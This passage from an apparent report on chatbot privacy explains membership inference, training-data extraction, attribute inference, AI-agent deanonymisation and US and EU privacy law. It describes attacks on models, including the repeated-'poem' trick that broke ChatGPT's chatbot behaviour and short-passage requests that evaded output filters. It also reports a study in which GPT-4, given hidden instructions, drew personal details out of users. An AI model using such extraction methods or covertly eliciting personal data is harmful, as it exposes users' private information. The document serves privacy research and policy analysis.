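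The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. The researchers inserted one document from each pair into the training data a single time. In 85.4% of pairs, the inserted document gained more in probability than its partner, so one exposure has a detectable effect. But the effect is usually too small to identify a particular document as training data. Even with the near-perfect reference model, the attack caught only 3.8% of inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. A refined version that allows for random variation within each document caught 8.8%. Attacks with no reference model caught at most 1.6%.

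At the 3.8% rate, a flagged document may be unlikely to be a member, depending on what share of the candidates are members. If 0.2% of the candidates were members, under 1% of the flagged documents would be. That share would rise to 17% if 5% of the candidates were members, and to 79% if half were.

Short texts could be more exposed. With a separate cutoff for each document type, the basic attack detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. A message to an assistant probably resembles a forum post more than a paper. But to reach these rates, an attacker would need an excellent reference model and similar texts known to be absent from the training data. When Banaei and colleagues used a more realistic reference, a model someone had retrained from the public recipe, the average detection rate across all document types fell from 16.5%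 to 8.2%.

Repetition made a large difference. The researchers inserted some scientific papers more than once, and the attack's success rose sharply:

| Times in the training data | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

The rates for repeated papers are approximate because each is based on about 100 pairs. The pattern suggests that Joan's single letter is much safer than an introduction she pastes at the top of every conversation, such as "I have type 2 diabetes and live at" followed by her address.

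Further training weakened the trace but did not remove it. Documents inserted near the start of the stage had at most about a fifth of their peak effect left by its end. The researchers then put the model through the full process that turns it into a chatbot, and 89% of the average remaining effect survived.

Only one of these benchmarks, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), used real chats. It tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models, using training texts that included WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with a chatbot. The average AUC was 0.60 for chats in one part of the data and 0.50 in another, while the better attacks reached 0.90 on worked solutions to maths problems. WildChat's collectors removed names and contact details before releasing it. Raw chats may be easier to detect, because unpredictable strings such as phone numbers give a model the most to memorise.

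The models in these experiments are much smaller than the strongest commercial ones. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the average AUC rose from 0.56 for a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.60 at 13 billion, then barely changed at 32 billion. This is some evidence that size alone won't make the attacks reliable, though nobody has published the same test on a frontier model with known training data.

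### Looking for a person instead of a text

An attacker may care less about one letter than about whether a provider used anything Joan wrote. In Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, the attacker has some texts by a person, none of which needs to be in the training data. People write in recognisable ways, so a model trained on some of Joan's messages should also fit her other messages slightly better. The attack compares the target model with a reference model and averages the result over the m texts the attacker has:

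T = (1/m) × Σ log [p_target(x_i) / p_reference(x_i)]

A high T suggests that the person contributed to the training data. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning models, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. They used Reddit comments, news articles and the emails of 136 employees of the energy company Enron. The attack was almost perfect on some datasets.

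The people most at risk were those who had supplied a large share of the data or who wrote unusually. Repeated features made things worse, and adding something like an email signature to a person's texts raised the AUC by up to 40%. The researchers also derived a ceiling for the average value of T:

average T ≤ α × D

Here α is the person's share of the training data, and D measures how much their writing differs from everyone else's. The ceiling is only a guide, because it assumes that the target and reference models fit their data perfectly, but it helps explain why a method that works on one company's email may fail on a popular assistant. An average Enron employee supplied 1/136 of the data. If 100 million people contributed equally to a provider's training data, the ceiling for an equally distinctive writer would be about 735,000 times lower.

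Combining texts can still make the evidence much stronger. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect, with 80% probability, that the model had trained on a set of documents. With only an earlier published version of the model as the reference, the test needed 87 pairs. A regular user writes far more than 87 messages. But the experiment used documents from many authors, and a model's fit can also improve on texts it was not trained on. Training on other papers improved the model's fit to deliberately excluded scientific papers by more than inclusion itself improved its fit to the inserted papers. An attacker could easily mistake such an improvement for evidence about Joan when the cause is that other people wrote about mortgage arrears.

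Another approach does not need the person's own texts. In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) start from a name and a few clues, such as an employer or a related person. They question the model with techniques borrowed from police interviewing, then train a classifier to judge from the similarities among its answers whether the training data included information about that person. The method needs only the text of the answers, which any chatbot user can see. Most other attacks need token probabilities, which a chat window does not show. The AUC reached 0.97 for people and was lower for organisations.

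This is the most worrying result for ordinary privacy because the attacker needs so little. But a positive result doesn't identify the source. The model could have learned about someone from a news article, a company website or a court record rather than a chat. The theory behind the method also assumes that a model never produces correct facts about someone absent from its training data, but a model might guess correctly about a person with a common name or a typical career.

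### When membership is itself a secret

To use ordinary membership inference, an attacker must already have the text. An insurer with a copy of Joan's letter already knows about her diabetes and her arrears. Testing the letter against the provider's model would tell the insurer only that the provider had trained on it, which has almost no bearing on her premium. Testing a rough reconstruction of the letter wouldn't work well, because Duan and colleagues found that changing a few tokens in a training text often made attacks confidently classify it as a non-member.

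Learning that someone's data was used to train a model can be sensitive in itself when everyone in the training data shares a sensitive trait. Shokri and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the clinical records of people with a particular disease, where knowing that a patient's record was used can reveal that the patient has the disease. Kandpal and colleagues describe a similar case, a language model fine-tuned only on data from users with a rare illness.

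Fine-tuned models are also easier to attack. According to Mireshghallah and Li, fine-tuning favours memorisation because it uses smaller datasets, goes through them more times and comes at the end of training. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) makes the same point about small groups of hospital patients. An attacker may also be able to get the model as it was before fine-tuning, which is the ideal reference, because a clinic will often start from a public model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that needs only this original model and the token probabilities of both versions. It focuses on the tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong, because both versions tend to predict the easy ones well.

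Suppose a diabetes clinic fine-tunes a chatbot on its patients' messages and makes it publicly available. An insurer has emails from 1,000 applicants, 20 of whom are patients at the clinic. A person-level attack that detects half the patients at a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 10 patients and about 10 other people. A flagged applicant's chance of being a patient would rise from 2% to about 50%. That would be enough to help the insurer choose whose medical history to examine more closely, though it would be a poor basis for refusing cover. The insurer would need access to the chatbot's token probabilities, but it would not have to buy any records.

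The clinic could estimate the danger before releasing the model. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio between a model's loss on new examples and its loss on training examples. A developer can calculate this ratio without running an attack. A clinic that finds a large ratio has good reason not to release the model.

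### Extraction without a candidate

In an extraction attack, the attacker prompts a model many times, collects the outputs, and uses a membership test to pick out those most likely to be copies of training text. Nicholas Carlini and others demonstrated this on the language model GPT-2, using snippets from the internet as prompts. False positives matter here too, because they lead the attacker to mistake invented text for memorised text.

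A model can recognise a text without being able to reproduce it. From the model they attacked, Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts with the strongest evidence of membership, of which 713 were indeed in the training data. They then calculated how hard it would be to make the model continue each text word for word from its first 50 tokens. Even for the easiest member, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success. This corresponds to a chance of roughly 1 in 100,000 on each attempt:

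attempts = log(1 − 0.9) / log(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 230,000

Researchers found no link between how easily an attacker can tell that a model was trained on a text and how easily an attacker can extract that text. A provider that tests its model with only one of the two attacks could therefore miss texts that are vulnerable to the other.

Memorised text is harder to extract from chatbots than from raw models, because chatbots answer a prompt instead of continuing it. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) explains that the usual test, which gives a model the start of a text and checks whether it produces the rest, therefore rarely works on chatbots, although they still contain the memorised text. One earlier attack got around this by telling ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" endlessly. After several hundred repetitions, the model stopped behaving like a chatbot. The 2026 paper's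 attempts to extract books relied partly on requesting short passages, which helped to evade companies' output filters.

Another method targets the conversations that developers use to turn a model into an assistant. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) gave OLMo 2 only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model wrote a user's question and then an answer. The study compared these results with the 939,000 conversations in the model's instruction data, using software that measures similarity of meaning as well as wording. The attack requires no knowledge of any particular user. If a provider includes real chats in this stage of training, the model may write questions that resemble customers' questions.

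In the experiment closest to private chats, Zhang and colleagues attacked task bots, which are chatbots that handle bookings and similar requests. Developers had fine-tuned the bots on customer dialogues. Each bot turns a conversation into a short record that might contain a restaurant's name, the time, the number of guests and a phone number. The attackers prompted the bot with the label that begins a record, generated many candidate records, and checked the 100 highest-ranked against the training data.

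| What the attackers supplied | Single details correct, best case | Whole records correct, best case |
|---|---|---|
| Only the label | 67% | 26% |
| The label and part of a record | 100% | Over 70% |

A phone number and a time would be useful to a fraudster, who could check whether a record is real by calling the number. However, the attackers needed the bot's token probabilities, and these are the best results, not typical ones. The bots had also learned to write records in a fixed format, which a general assistant doesn't do. A better comparison for chat records would be a bank's or clinic's own bot, fine-tuned on its customers' conversations.

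### How the two risks compare for chat users

Extraction is the more dangerous attack because it can give an insurer or fraudster a fact they did not have. An attacker who extracted Joan's whole letter would also get her name and address, unless the provider had removed them before training. But an attacker is very unlikely to extract one letter that a large model processed once. Mireshghallah and Li go further and argue that researchers overrate word-for-word leaks from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, especially when a text appeared fewer than four times.

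They do, however, regard memorisation during fine-tuning and post-training as a real risk, and developers may use customers' conversations at those stages. A user can't tell from a provider's terms whether a chat will enter the training data once or several times. Either way, Joan protects herself better by opting out before she writes than by deleting the chat afterwards.

Fraudsters and insurers also have easier options. A fraudster who extracts text from a general assistant gets fragments about strangers and must work out which are true, while a stolen login gives access to complete conversations under the owner's name. Nobody in these studies recovered a consumer's private chat from a commercial assistant, and several of the researchers tried hard to recover other kinds of text.

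Users already have the candidate texts that membership inference needs. Joan could in principle use her own letter to check whether her provider respected her opt-out. One letter would not be enough, but a group of volunteers could use the design of Banaei and colleagues. Each would write pairs of similar messages, toss a coin to choose which to send, and keep the other private. If the provider had respected their opt-outs, its next model should fit the sent messages no better than the unsent ones. To test a frontier model, the volunteers would probably need far more than 13 pairs, along with token probabilities and a close reference model. The provider has both, so a regulator with access to its systems could run the test much more easily.

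## Experiments that infer traits and identity from text

Someone who has a user's messages can ask a language model what the messages reveal about the writer, without attacking any model trained on them. Researchers have tested two versions of this. In attribute inference, the model deduces a trait, such as income or illness, that the text does not state. In re-identification, it works out who wrote the text.

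### Guessing traits from Reddit comments

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first large test. They spent about 112 hours reading 520 public Reddit profiles and labelling up to eight traits for each: sex, age, location, place of birth, education, occupation, relationship status and income. They then asked nine language models to guess the same traits. In one illustration, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

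GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%. It was most accurate on sex (98%) and least accurate on income (63%, from only 40 labels). The models cost about a hundredth as much as the human labellers and worked 240 times as fast. The labellers had the advantage of seeing which forum each comment came from and using search engines.

These figures measure agreement with human labels, since the Reddit users never confirmed their traits. The researchers scored only traits that a person could label with reasonable certainty, about two of the eight per profile. GPT-4 was therefore good at finding what a careful reader would find, but the test doesn't show that it could infer all eight traits for any given user.

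The researchers then masked names, places, organisations, dates, ages and sums of money with a commercial anonymising tool. GPT-4 still guessed the location correctly about 55% of the time, down from 86%. Masking worked well when a comment stated the trait outright but did little when the clue was a local phrase or habit, because the tool doesn't treat those as identifiers.

A chatbot can also draw out clues to users' personal details. Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 play a friendly companion with hidden instructions to find out where users lived, their age and their sex. The simulated users had instructions not to reveal these facts, but the chatbot guessed them correctly 59% of the time.

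### Guessing traits from conversations with assistants

Zaman and Garimella tested attribute inference on the real ChatGPT histories they had collected in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. For the remaining 1,057 users, they asked Llama 3.3, a freely available model, to guess three traits. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a group's members the model finds with how often it is right when it assigns someone to that group. A perfect score is 1.

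| Trait | Llama 3.3 | Always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Some of the model's success at identifying users' countries is unsurprising, since a history written in Portuguese points to Brazil. Its errors followed stereotypes. In its explanations, the model treated technical questions as signs of a man, technical skill or fluent English as signs of a Westerner, and current interests as signs of youth. It labeled 165 of the 360 women as men, assigned the wrong country to about half of the Pakistani users, and placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

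The researchers also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian users. Chats predicted age, education and voting preference best, but Google searches were better for income (0.62 against 0.56) and YouTube searches were better for religion. A company that already has someone's search history would therefore learn less from their chats than these scores suggest.

Personality is harder to infer. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, tested this on over 62,000 chats from 668 ChatGPT users in the United States and Britain. Accuracy was at most 60%, according to *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026). Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, compared three models' guesses with the questionnaire scores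 of 555 people they had interviewed, and concluded that such inferences need caution.

For *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), Wang, Keedy and colleagues built 240 fictional users from answers to a US health survey. Claude, instructed to treat personal information as private, played each user in a conversation with a support chatbot. Another model could recover 33% to 41% of the 21 traits in a user's profile from one conversation. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. It could infer all six of the most sensitive traits in 45% of conversations.

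Short conversations exposed as much as long ones, which is more informative than the expected finding that conversations about mental health reveal something about it. Accuracy may be lower for real users, because a language model playing a depressed person may express the illness in ways that another model easily recognises.

### Putting a name to a text

In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, a 2025 study of Reddit users, researchers used inferred traits as LinkedIn search filters to narrow the list of people who might have written the posts. In 2026, several teams had AI agents with web search carry out the whole identification process.

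Many of these experiments used a collection of 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic published in December 2025 after redacting some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected 24 scientists who described published work and had an agent look for the publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Some matches were dissertations, which have only one author. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

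In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify people from the same interviews and from a second set where the identities were known. For the second set, they found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and names and asked an agent to recover them, which cost $1 to $4 per person.

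Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested an agent on 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own research group, with names and email addresses masked. The agent combined an affiliation and rough location with a research topic, then used publications and dates to settle on one person. They also tested it on 40 search histories that AOL released in 2006.

In October, Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. To test against known answers, they also had a model write 822 fictional interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit.

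| Experiment | Texts | Correct names | Wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists' interviews | 6 matched to publications | One further match unconfirmed |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists' interviews | 9 | 2 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News users | 226 | 25 |
| Ko and colleagues | 40 AOL search histories | 10 | Not reported |
| Ko and colleagues | 30 ChatGPT conversations | 1 | Not reported |
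| Wen and Li | 1,250 interviews | 43 probable matches | Unknown |
| Wen and Li | 822 fictional interviews | 47% to 48% for the best models | 3% to 11% of confident answers for the six strongest set-ups |

Success depended heavily on how much the person had published about themselves. The Hacker News users had linked their own CVs, whereas most of the 1,250 interviewees had ordinary jobs. Among the fictional interviews, models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors on average, but only 6% of actors, whose film credits overlap with those of many colleagues. The one person identified from ChatGPT conversations was a researcher, and the team could confirm the name because its group had at most 12 possible users. The real interviews had no verified identities to check against, so the researchers judged the matches themselves or counted names that recurred across repeated runs.

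Identifying people also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to a fixed pool of Hacker News accounts, keeping precision (the share of matches that are correct) at 90%. Recall, the share of people found, fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. They extrapolate that recall would be about 45% with a million candidates, but this is a rough guess.

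Every person in that test had an account in the pool, but a real attacker often searches for people who don't. This lowers the share of the attacker's answers that are right, as it does in membership inference.

Suppose an attacker correctly names 50% of the people in the pool, confuses another 5% of them with someone else, and attaches a name to 2% of the people who aren't in it. Precision, the share of the attacker's matches that are correct, is 91% if everyone is in the pool, 68% if one in ten is, and 20% if one in a hundred is. An attacker can compensate by accepting only the most certain matches. In a test by Lermen and colleagues on Reddit accounts, this still found about 9% of the people who had a match, at 90% precision, when only one person in 10,000 had one.

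### Joan's chats without her name

Suppose Joan's provider deletes her name, address and loan number everywhere, including in the letter, and keeps her conversations together under a code.

| What the text still contains | What a profile would gain | Who could use it to identify her |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap meal plan for diabetes | Diabetes; probably a low income | Someone with medical or shopping records |
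| A letter about two missed mortgage payments | Homeowner in arrears; perhaps the only earner | Her lender, from the dates and amounts |
| Sleep after a warehouse night shift, and an aching back | Likely pay; possible back trouble or insomnia | Her employer or a colleague |
| The value of her car | Its age and model; perhaps her region | Someone with vehicle records |
| Thanks to her sister for a loan | No savings; family support | Her sister |

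The combination may fit almost nobody else. If the traits are independent, the expected number of people who share them is:

matches = N × s₁ × s₂ × s₃

Suppose the letter shows that Joan lives in a county with 200,000 adults. Suppose also that one in 200 works nights in a warehouse, one in 10 has diabetes and one in 50 is two mortgage payments behind. If these traits were unrelated, about two people would have all three. The real number would be somewhat higher, because debt, illness and night work tend to occur together.

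A stranger with a search engine would probably still fail to name Joan, because she has no publications or professional web page, and no public site lists warehouse workers with diabetes. The danger comes from someone who already has a list to check her details against, such as her lender or an insurer with a file of applicants. If the lender later began foreclosure, a public notice could also supply her name.

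Once someone knows a person's name, an agent can collect other public information about that person. Mireshghallah and Li show ChatGPT's research tool finding the name of a person's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code, the kind of fact that password-recovery questions ask for.

### What "de-identified" promises

Wen and Li also tested ordinary masking software on 143 fictional interviews in which at least one model had already named the right person. The software changed only 0.42% of the characters, and at least one model still named the right person in 85.3% of the interviews. Replacing revealing details with false ones cut the models' average accuracy from 75% to 34%, but it also made the interviews untrue. A company can therefore honestly call text de-identified after removing the names, even though a reader could still work out who wrote it.

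How much this matters depends on who gets the text and how much of it belongs to one person. Training copies normally stay with the provider, but the longer it keeps them, the better the tools for reading them become. Using web search on the same 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, named 42% of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95%.

Prompt databases on sale carry more risk because buyers can run any software on them. A code that links each user's prompts makes it easier to identify that person. When Lermen and colleagues tried to match people across Reddit film forums, they succeeded for 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten. A database with one prompt per user is much safer than one with complete histories, unless the prompt is as revealing as Joan's letter.

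The court's limits on who may read the 20 million logs in the New York Times case protect users more than the removal of identifiers does. Even a well-meaning reader who used an AI agent could identify someone by accident. Ko and colleagues asked agents to analyse two tables of ten people each, with one person in both. Claude 4.5 linked that person's records in 70% to 80% of cases, although the request had nothing to do with identity. An instruction to protect privacy cut this to 7%.

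### When the inference is wrong

Inaccurate inferences can still harm people if someone acts on them. Suppose an insurer screens 1,000 applicants for diabetes using software that reads their chats, and 100 of them have it. The software correctly flags 80 of the 100 but also flags 90 of the other 900, so more than half of the people it flags don't have diabetes. If the insurer charges everyone flagged $300 instead of $100, those 90 people each overpay by $200.

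The software could also draw false conclusions about Joan. She sleeps badly because she works nights, but a disability insurer might receive the label "insomnia" or "depression". She couldn't correct that label as she could a mistake on an application form, because she would never have seen it.

Errors based on stereotypes would repeatedly affect the same groups, such as women who ask technical questions, so an insurer couldn't count on those errors averaging out.

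A wrong name can harm someone who never used the assistant. In Wen and Li's test, models sometimes retrieved a page about the right person and then gave a different answer. In 82% of those cases, they named another specific person. If an agent attributed Joan's letter to another woman in her county, that woman could lose a loan over mortgage payments she had never missed.

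## Health and financial privacy law as models

In the United States, legal protection for a private fact depends mostly on who receives it. Suppose Joan tells her doctor, her bank, a wellness app that logs her meals, and an AI assistant that she has diabetes and is behind on her mortgage. Further disclosure could harm her equally in all four cases, but different laws apply.

| Listener | Main US law | Secondary uses the law bars | Who can enforce it |
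|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | HIPAA, the federal health privacy law | Sale, most marketing, and disclosure to a life insurer or employer, unless Joan authorises it in writing | The federal health department and state attorneys general |
| Bank | Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act; Fair Credit Reporting Act for credit reports | Sharing with unrelated companies for their own purposes, if Joan has opted out | Federal regulators; Joan can sue under parts of the credit-reporting law |
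| Wellness app | Federal Trade Commission Act; some state laws | Uses that break the app's promises or are otherwise unfair; in Washington state, selling health data without a signed authorisation | The FTC and state attorneys general; in Washington, Joan too |
| AI assistant | The same laws as the app | The same uses, but the remark about her mortgage has less protection than her diagnosis | The same as for the app |

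### How HIPAA works

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA, covers healthcare providers that bill electronically, health insurers, and the clearinghouses that process claims between them. It also applies to their contractors, such as a company that stores a hospital's files. A doctor can use a patient's record without the patient's permission to provide treatment, get paid and run the practice. HIPAA also allows disclosures in other cases, such as for public health reporting or in response to a court order.

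For most other purposes, the doctor needs a signed authorisation that specifies the information, the recipient, the purpose and an expiry date or event. Joan can usually refuse to sign without losing her treatment, and she can revoke her authorisation later. A life insurer normally gets her medical records because she signs such a form when she applies, so she knows that the insurer will see them. She would not know if the insurer bought her chats.

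Under HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule, staff who use or disclose health information for a permitted purpose other than treatment should limit it to what the task requires. A billing clerk needs a patient's diagnosis to submit a claim but doesn't need the doctor's note about the patient's mortgage. A similar rule for AI providers would let a safety reviewer read the message that triggered a filter, but not months of other conversations.

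HIPAA's de-identification rule is a poor model for chats. The law no longer applies to a record after de-identification, and one accepted method is to remove 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers and most dates. That method works better for a table of test results than for free text, in which people describe their jobs and families. Wen and Li's models could still identify the writers of most of the masked interviews they tested.

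### How the bank's rules work

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 covers companies that provide financial services. A bank must give customers a notice of its privacy practices and must let them opt out before it shares their non-public information with unrelated companies. The opt-out has many exceptions, including for sharing with companies that process the bank's transactions. The law also bans tricking a bank or its customers into revealing customer information.

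Financial privacy law is weaker than HIPAA because it allows sharing unless the customer objects. The training settings of most AI assistants work the same way.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act's limits on reuse are a better model. A company that receives a customer's data under one of the act's exceptions can use the data only for that exception's purpose. For example, a firm that prints a bank's statements can't use the addresses for its own marketing. HIPAA has no equivalent rule for most outside recipients, so a patient's data can lose federal protection after a lawful disclosure.

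Joan's bank can also report her missed payments to credit bureaus without letting her opt out. Lenders usually do this once a payment is 30 days late, so Joan's missed payments are probably already on her credit report. Home and car insurers in many states lawfully use credit information to set prices. These insurers would learn little new about the mortgage from her chats, but more about debts that no lender has reported, such as the loan from her sister.

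### Whether credit-reporting law covers scores drawn from chats

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates consumer reporting agencies, companies that regularly collect or evaluate information about people in order to supply consumer reports to others. Information becomes a consumer report if it meets two conditions:

1. It bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living.
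2. Someone uses it, expects to use it or collected it to help decide the person's eligibility for credit, insurance, employment or a few similar purposes.

A score for Joan's likelihood of diabetes or financial trouble clearly meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on the seller and the buyer.

| Transaction | Would the act apply? |
|---|---|
| A data broker buys copied chats and sells diabetes scores to life insurers | Very probably |
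| An AI provider sells insurers scores drawn from its own users' chats | Probably, but the provider has a possible defence |
| A broker sells a company a mailing list of people who discuss debt | Often not, if nobody uses the list to decide eligibility |
| A lender notices which of its own ads Joan clicked in ChatGPT | Probably not, because the lender collects this information itself |

The act excludes reports that contain only the reporter's own "transactions or experiences" with the consumer, which lets a shop tell a lender whether a customer paid her bills. A provider could argue that its conversations with Joan are its own experience of her. But her diabetes and her arrears with her lender are not dealings between her and the provider, and a score inferred from her words is more than a record of such dealings. No court is known to have ruled on whether the exclusion covers chats.

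A disclaimer would not necessarily protect the seller. In 2012 Spokeo, a website that compiles profiles of people, paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had marketed its profiles to recruiters without following the act. Spokeo had told users not to use the site this way, but the FTC considered the warning insufficient because the company had promoted that use.

If the act applied, Joan would gain several protections:

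- The buyer would need a permissible purpose. Insurance underwriting is one, and a plan to defraud her is not.
- An agency generally could not give an insurer her medical information without her consent. The act's definition of medical information includes health information derived from the consumer herself, so it appears to cover a diagnosis she typed into a chat.
- If an insurer refused her or charged her more because of the report, it would have to send her an adverse-action notice naming the agency. She could then get a free copy and dispute any errors.
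- She could sue. For wilful violations, a court can award $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of financial loss, which comes to at least $10 million for a class of 100,000 people.

The act also requires reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy." A seller would struggle to meet that standard with software that wrongly flags more people than it correctly identifies, as in the previous section's diabetes example.

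An insurer that buys chat-derived scores and sends no notices violates the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but the act can be enforced only if someone discovers the sale. The act also doesn't cover much of the data-broker trade. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating brokers that sell certain financial data, such as income, as consumer reporting agencies regardless of the buyer's purpose. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

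### The gap in genetic privacy law

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic information to set prices or deny coverage, and bars employers from using it in employment decisions. Genetic information includes family medical history, so if Joan told an assistant that her mother and grandmother had Huntington's disease, that remark would count as genetic information. A remark about her own diabetes would not, because she already has the disease.

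The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act doesn't apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance. Those insurers have the strongest financial reasons to want a warning of future illness, and in most states they can ask about genetic tests. Florida extended its own ban on insurers' use of genetic information to them in 2020.

A law that barred only health insurers from using chat records would do little for Joan, since the Affordable Care Act already stops them from charging her more for diabetes. A general ban on using confided facts for underwriting would protect her better, but it would also bring back adverse selection unless insurers could still ask applicants about their health directly.

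### Rules that reach ordinary apps

HIPAA doesn't cover most wellness apps, so the FTC has used its general power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 it acted against GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, and BetterHelp, an online therapy service. According to the FTC, both had promised to protect people's health information and then shared it with advertising companies.

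GoodRx told Facebook and Google which medicines and conditions its users had looked up, and later agreed to pay $1.5 million. BetterHelp sent customers' email addresses to companies such as Facebook and Snapchat, revealing that those customers had sought therapy, and agreed to pay $7.8 million for refunds. The settlements barred both companies from sharing health data for advertising. GoodRx passed on information partly through trackers, so its case closely resembles that of the chatbot sites that sent conversation titles to Meta.

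These cases rested largely on broken promises. A provider that reserves broad rights in its terms has fewer promises to break, although the FTC can also challenge a practice as unfair. The agency also accused GoodRx of breaking a rule requiring companies that keep personal health records to notify people after an unauthorised disclosure. The rule covers records that can draw health information from several sources and are managed mainly for the individual. An assistant that combines hospital records with data from a fitness tracker probably keeps such a record, but a single remark about diabetes in an ordinary chat may not count as one.

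Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 requires a company to get consent before it collects or shares health data beyond what is necessary for the service the person requested. To sell the data, the company needs a separate signed authorisation, which expires after a year. Residents can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

The Washington law also covers health information inferred from other data, including by machine learning. If a provider labels Joan as diabetic because she asks for low-sugar recipes, the label can count as health data even though she never mentioned an illness. The law therefore covers the first step in King's scenario of a health label reaching an insurer. It doesn't cover debts, so protection for Joan's remark about her mortgage would depend on general privacy laws such as California's, which lets people opt out of the sale of their personal data.

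### Europe's approach

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply to all four listeners if Joan lived in the European Union. Under purpose limitation, its central rule for secondary use, a company must collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and can't later use the data for an incompatible purpose. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible, the company must consider how closely it relates to the original one, the context in which the data were collected, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for the person, and any safeguards.

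This test is clear at the extremes. Using Joan's chat to fix a fault in the meal planner is close to her original purpose, while selling the chat to a life insurer is far from it and could cost her money. Using the chat to train the next model is harder to judge, and providers try to avoid the question by listing training as a purpose from the start.

EU law gives health data additional protection. A company needs explicit consent or must meet one of a short list of other exceptions, which doesn't include the "legitimate interests" that OpenAI and Google rely on for training. It is therefore harder for providers to justify training on what a user says about her diabetes than on what she says about her overdue bills. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a limited exception for AI development.

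The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the EU's highest court applied this to SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A company that sold scores based on users' chats therefore could not avoid responsibility just by leaving an insurer to make the final decision.

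National regulators enforce the GDPR and can impose fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. People can also sue for compensation. Europeans still depend on regulators finding out what happens inside companies, but the GDPR applies whether they confide in a doctor or an app.

### How the health and finance features are covered now

In July 2026 OpenAI launched Health in ChatGPT, which lets adults in the United States connect medical records and Apple Health data. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026), about an earlier version, noted that OpenAI did not describe the feature as HIPAA compliant, because HIPAA does not cover consumer health apps. If a patient sent her record to ChatGPT, HIPAA would still cover the clinic's copy but not the one she sent. OpenAI sells hospitals separate products that can meet HIPAA's requirements, according to *ChatGPT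 Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected* (2026) from Paubox, a company that markets secure email to healthcare providers.

Where HIPAA does not apply, much of users' protection depends on OpenAI's own promises, which have already changed. In January 2026, OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* that it did not train its main models on conversations in Health. In July, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) extended this promise to any conversation that used connected records, whatever the user's training setting. But OpenAI says in its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, that it may use such conversations to improve its models, depending on the user's settings.

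OpenAI still excludes the synced records themselves from training and ad targeting, but conversations can include information from them. Suppose Joan connects her clinic's records in January 2027 and asks what her latest blood sugar result means. ChatGPT's answer will probably include the result. The July terms would have kept that answer out of training, but the November terms allow OpenAI to train on it unless she has turned off the setting.

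OpenAI acknowledges in the November notice that some of this information may count as consumer health data under Washington and Nevada law. Those laws define health data by what the data reveal, so they could also protect a diagnosis Joan types into an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, even if she has not connected a medical record.

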